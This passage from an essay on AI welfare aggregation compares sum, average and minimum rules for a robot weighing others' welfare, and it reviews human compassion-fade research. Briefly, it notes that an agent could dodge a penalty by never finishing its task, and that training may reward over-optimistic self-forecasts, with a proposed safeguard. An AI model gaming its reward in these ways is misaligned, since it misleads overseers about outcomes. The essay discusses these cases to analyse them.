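An animal shelter holds a crowd of this kind. Suppose the robot can shut all the cats in a room full of wall sockets, and the effort counts as a loss of 1 to itself. It expects each cat to gain 1, but each cat is frightened and loses 1. If the robot gives each cat a weight of 0.05 and adds up the estimates, it leaves a single cat alone, because the expected gain of 0.05 is less than the effort. With more than twenty cats, it shuts them in. With 200, it expects a net gain of 0.05 × 200 − 1 = 9, but the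 actual result at the same weight is −11. So a weight low enough to be safe with one cat isn't safe with 200. A robot that averaged the estimates would never shut the cats in, because it would count all of them together as one.

Shared errors are also easier to correct, at least if the robot knows who shares them. Once it learns that a few of the cats are afraid of sockets, it can correct its estimate for all 200. Correcting 200 unrelated mistakes would take evidence about every cat.

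The minimum makes independent errors worse, because the lowest estimate is likely to be one that is too low. If 100 people are equally well off and the robot's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, its lowest estimate will be about 2.5 below the truth. The robot will then help the person whose welfare it has underestimated most. A shared error can also mislead it. A robot that hates rain may judge the ducks in a rainy square to be worst off, and attend to them while a person lies nearby with a sprained ankle.

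### Parties the robot never sees

A self-referenced estimate scores steps in the other party's life, so the robot can't make one for a party it never observes. If the robot rinses paint down a drain that empties into a pond where it never observes the fish, they add nothing to its total, whatever it does. The effect is the same as if it had decided that paint is harmless to them.

Future people are even harder to include because nobody can observe them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues come closest to including them, since the main version of their method is for parties that act after the agent has finished. In one version of their box-building game, the second agent arrives after the first has left. If the first agent gives the newcomer any positive weight, it puts the only key back before leaving. With larger weights, it also sets out materials that the newcomer could have collected with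 the same effort or less. The two agents' total reward is highest at an intermediate weight.

This worked because the experimenters gave the first agent the newcomer's value function, which nobody can do for people born in 2150. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that the bonus comes only when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects to leave others worse off can avoid the penalty by never finishing. They prove that this won't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward and it doesn't discount the future.

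Most agents discount the future, and the effect depends heavily on the length of a time step. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 37% of what it would today, but with the same factor per day it counts for practically nothing.

An agent's choices may also affect how many future people there are, and the three rules then give different results even if every estimate is right. Suppose everyone alive has a welfare of 5 and the agent can bring about one more life with a welfare of 2. The sum rises by 2, the average falls slightly, and the minimum drops from 5 to 2. Adding a person can never by itself raise the minimum, however good that person's life will be.

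### Why large numbers leave people cold

People also respond weakly to large and distant groups. Some psychologists think compassion begins to fade with the second victim. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to one poor child or to two. In a hypothetical version, the students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. With real money the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Students also felt better about giving to one child, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in donations. The decline reversed when Västfjäll and colleagues described several children as a single unit.

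Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in the meta-analytic review *Helping one or helping many?*, call such demonstrations common and note that researchers explain them in different ways. Other attempts to find the effect have failed, including *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. A related idea is that people give more to a victim they can identify than to an anonymous statistic. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known experiment on this idea, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found the opposite of fading on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where appeals for larger groups raised more money. Meier attributes this to visitors being able to compare many appeals side by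 side.

There is better evidence that concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each flood project. On average, they gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain, about £23,000 to save 32 people (£721 per person saved), and about £76,000 to save nearly 11,000 people (£7.04 per person saved). The £100,000 limit explains some of the drop in the amount per person for the largest groups, but almost nobody reached it for groups of 32 or fewer.

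The same volunteers then lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about people at risk of dying. Their brain responses fell as the number of British lives at risk rose. For lives abroad, responses were low for one person, higher for moderate numbers and low again for the largest. Responses to a possible loss of lottery credits rose with the amount. So their brains could respond more strongly to larger numbers, but didn't do so in the same way for lives.

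Byrnes's account of human concern depends on a trigger that fires when someone thinks of another person. A reader pointed out that compassion doesn't seem to grow with the number of victims, while stage fright does seem to grow with the size of the audience. Byrnes replied that a news report about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the signals that produce social feelings, whereas a speaker on a stage can make eye contact with one real person after another, and each look sets off those signals at full strength. Byrnes described much of this reply as low-confidence brainstorming. The reply explains why a headline moves people less than a face does, but not why the response to British lives fell as the number rose, since all the headlines were equally abstract.

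A machine needn't share the human limit on attention. It can score 10,000 people as carefully as one and add up the results, and the total is the same whether or not there is another group for comparison. It also doesn't find a large total painful to think about, although a robot that can choose where to point its camera may still have a reason to look away.

But designers can build a similar insensitivity into the formula. A robot that averages treats a loss of 0.5 per person as equally bad whether it affects three people or three million, which makes it less sensitive to numbers than the volunteers with their flood money. The policy-update version has another insensitivity because it standardises each peer's scores before combining them. If all of a peer's rewards and expected rewards became ten times larger, its standardised scores would stay the same.

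Like people, a machine that depends on observing others has trouble empathizing with those who are far away. In people, a distant victim still competes with a nearby one for attention, but a robot that scores only what its cameras record leaves the distant victim out entirely.

### Reasoning about distant parties

A defender of the proxy could reply that people can care about strangers they will never meet by thinking about them, and so could a machine. The robot could learn where the drain leads, work out that there are fish in the pond and include them in its decision. This is a good reply, but whether the result is still simulation depends on where the robot gets the number for each fish.

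If the robot imagines itself in the fish's place, in a pond full of paint, and scores that with its own reward function, it is still using the proxy. Imagining lets it include parties it has never seen, but it makes the same mistakes about them. A sealed robot that has never suffered from being under water or covered in paint will give the fish a score of 0. It may also imagine the pond wrongly.

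The robot could instead use a welfare model built from research on fish. The model might include the estimate that a litre of paint kills about forty fish, and count each death as −5. Such a model covers large numbers of fish and distant ponds, and it could cover fish that haven't hatched yet. But it isn't simulation, because the robot's own experience plays no part. Someone also has to supply the list of harms and their weights.

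Reasoning of this kind may suit machines better than people. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic taught people that donors tend to favour identifiable victims over statistical ones. They then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones, so reasoning only weakened their sympathy. (The failed replication concerns the preference for identifiable victims in this work.) For a machine, a −5 from a welfare model has the same effect on a decision as a −5 from simulating someone in front of the camera.

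A designer could also combine the two methods by having the robot simulate one typical person and multiply the result by the number of people affected. This takes little computation, and the total grows with the number of people, but any error in the simulation is repeated for every person. If the robot misjudges the typical person by 0.1, its total for a million people is off by 100,000. Simulating a varied sample of people would cancel some of the error, but not the part that comes from the robot's own tastes.

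Such errors are also harder for the robot to discover. A cat can show the robot that its forecast is wrong by walking away from a socket, but a person born in 2150 can't do that now. If the robot's reward depends on its own forecasts, training may favour forecasts that are too optimistic, because no later observation lowers the score. A designer could reduce this risk by training the forecasting model separately, on past cases with known outcomes, and preventing the robot from changing it.
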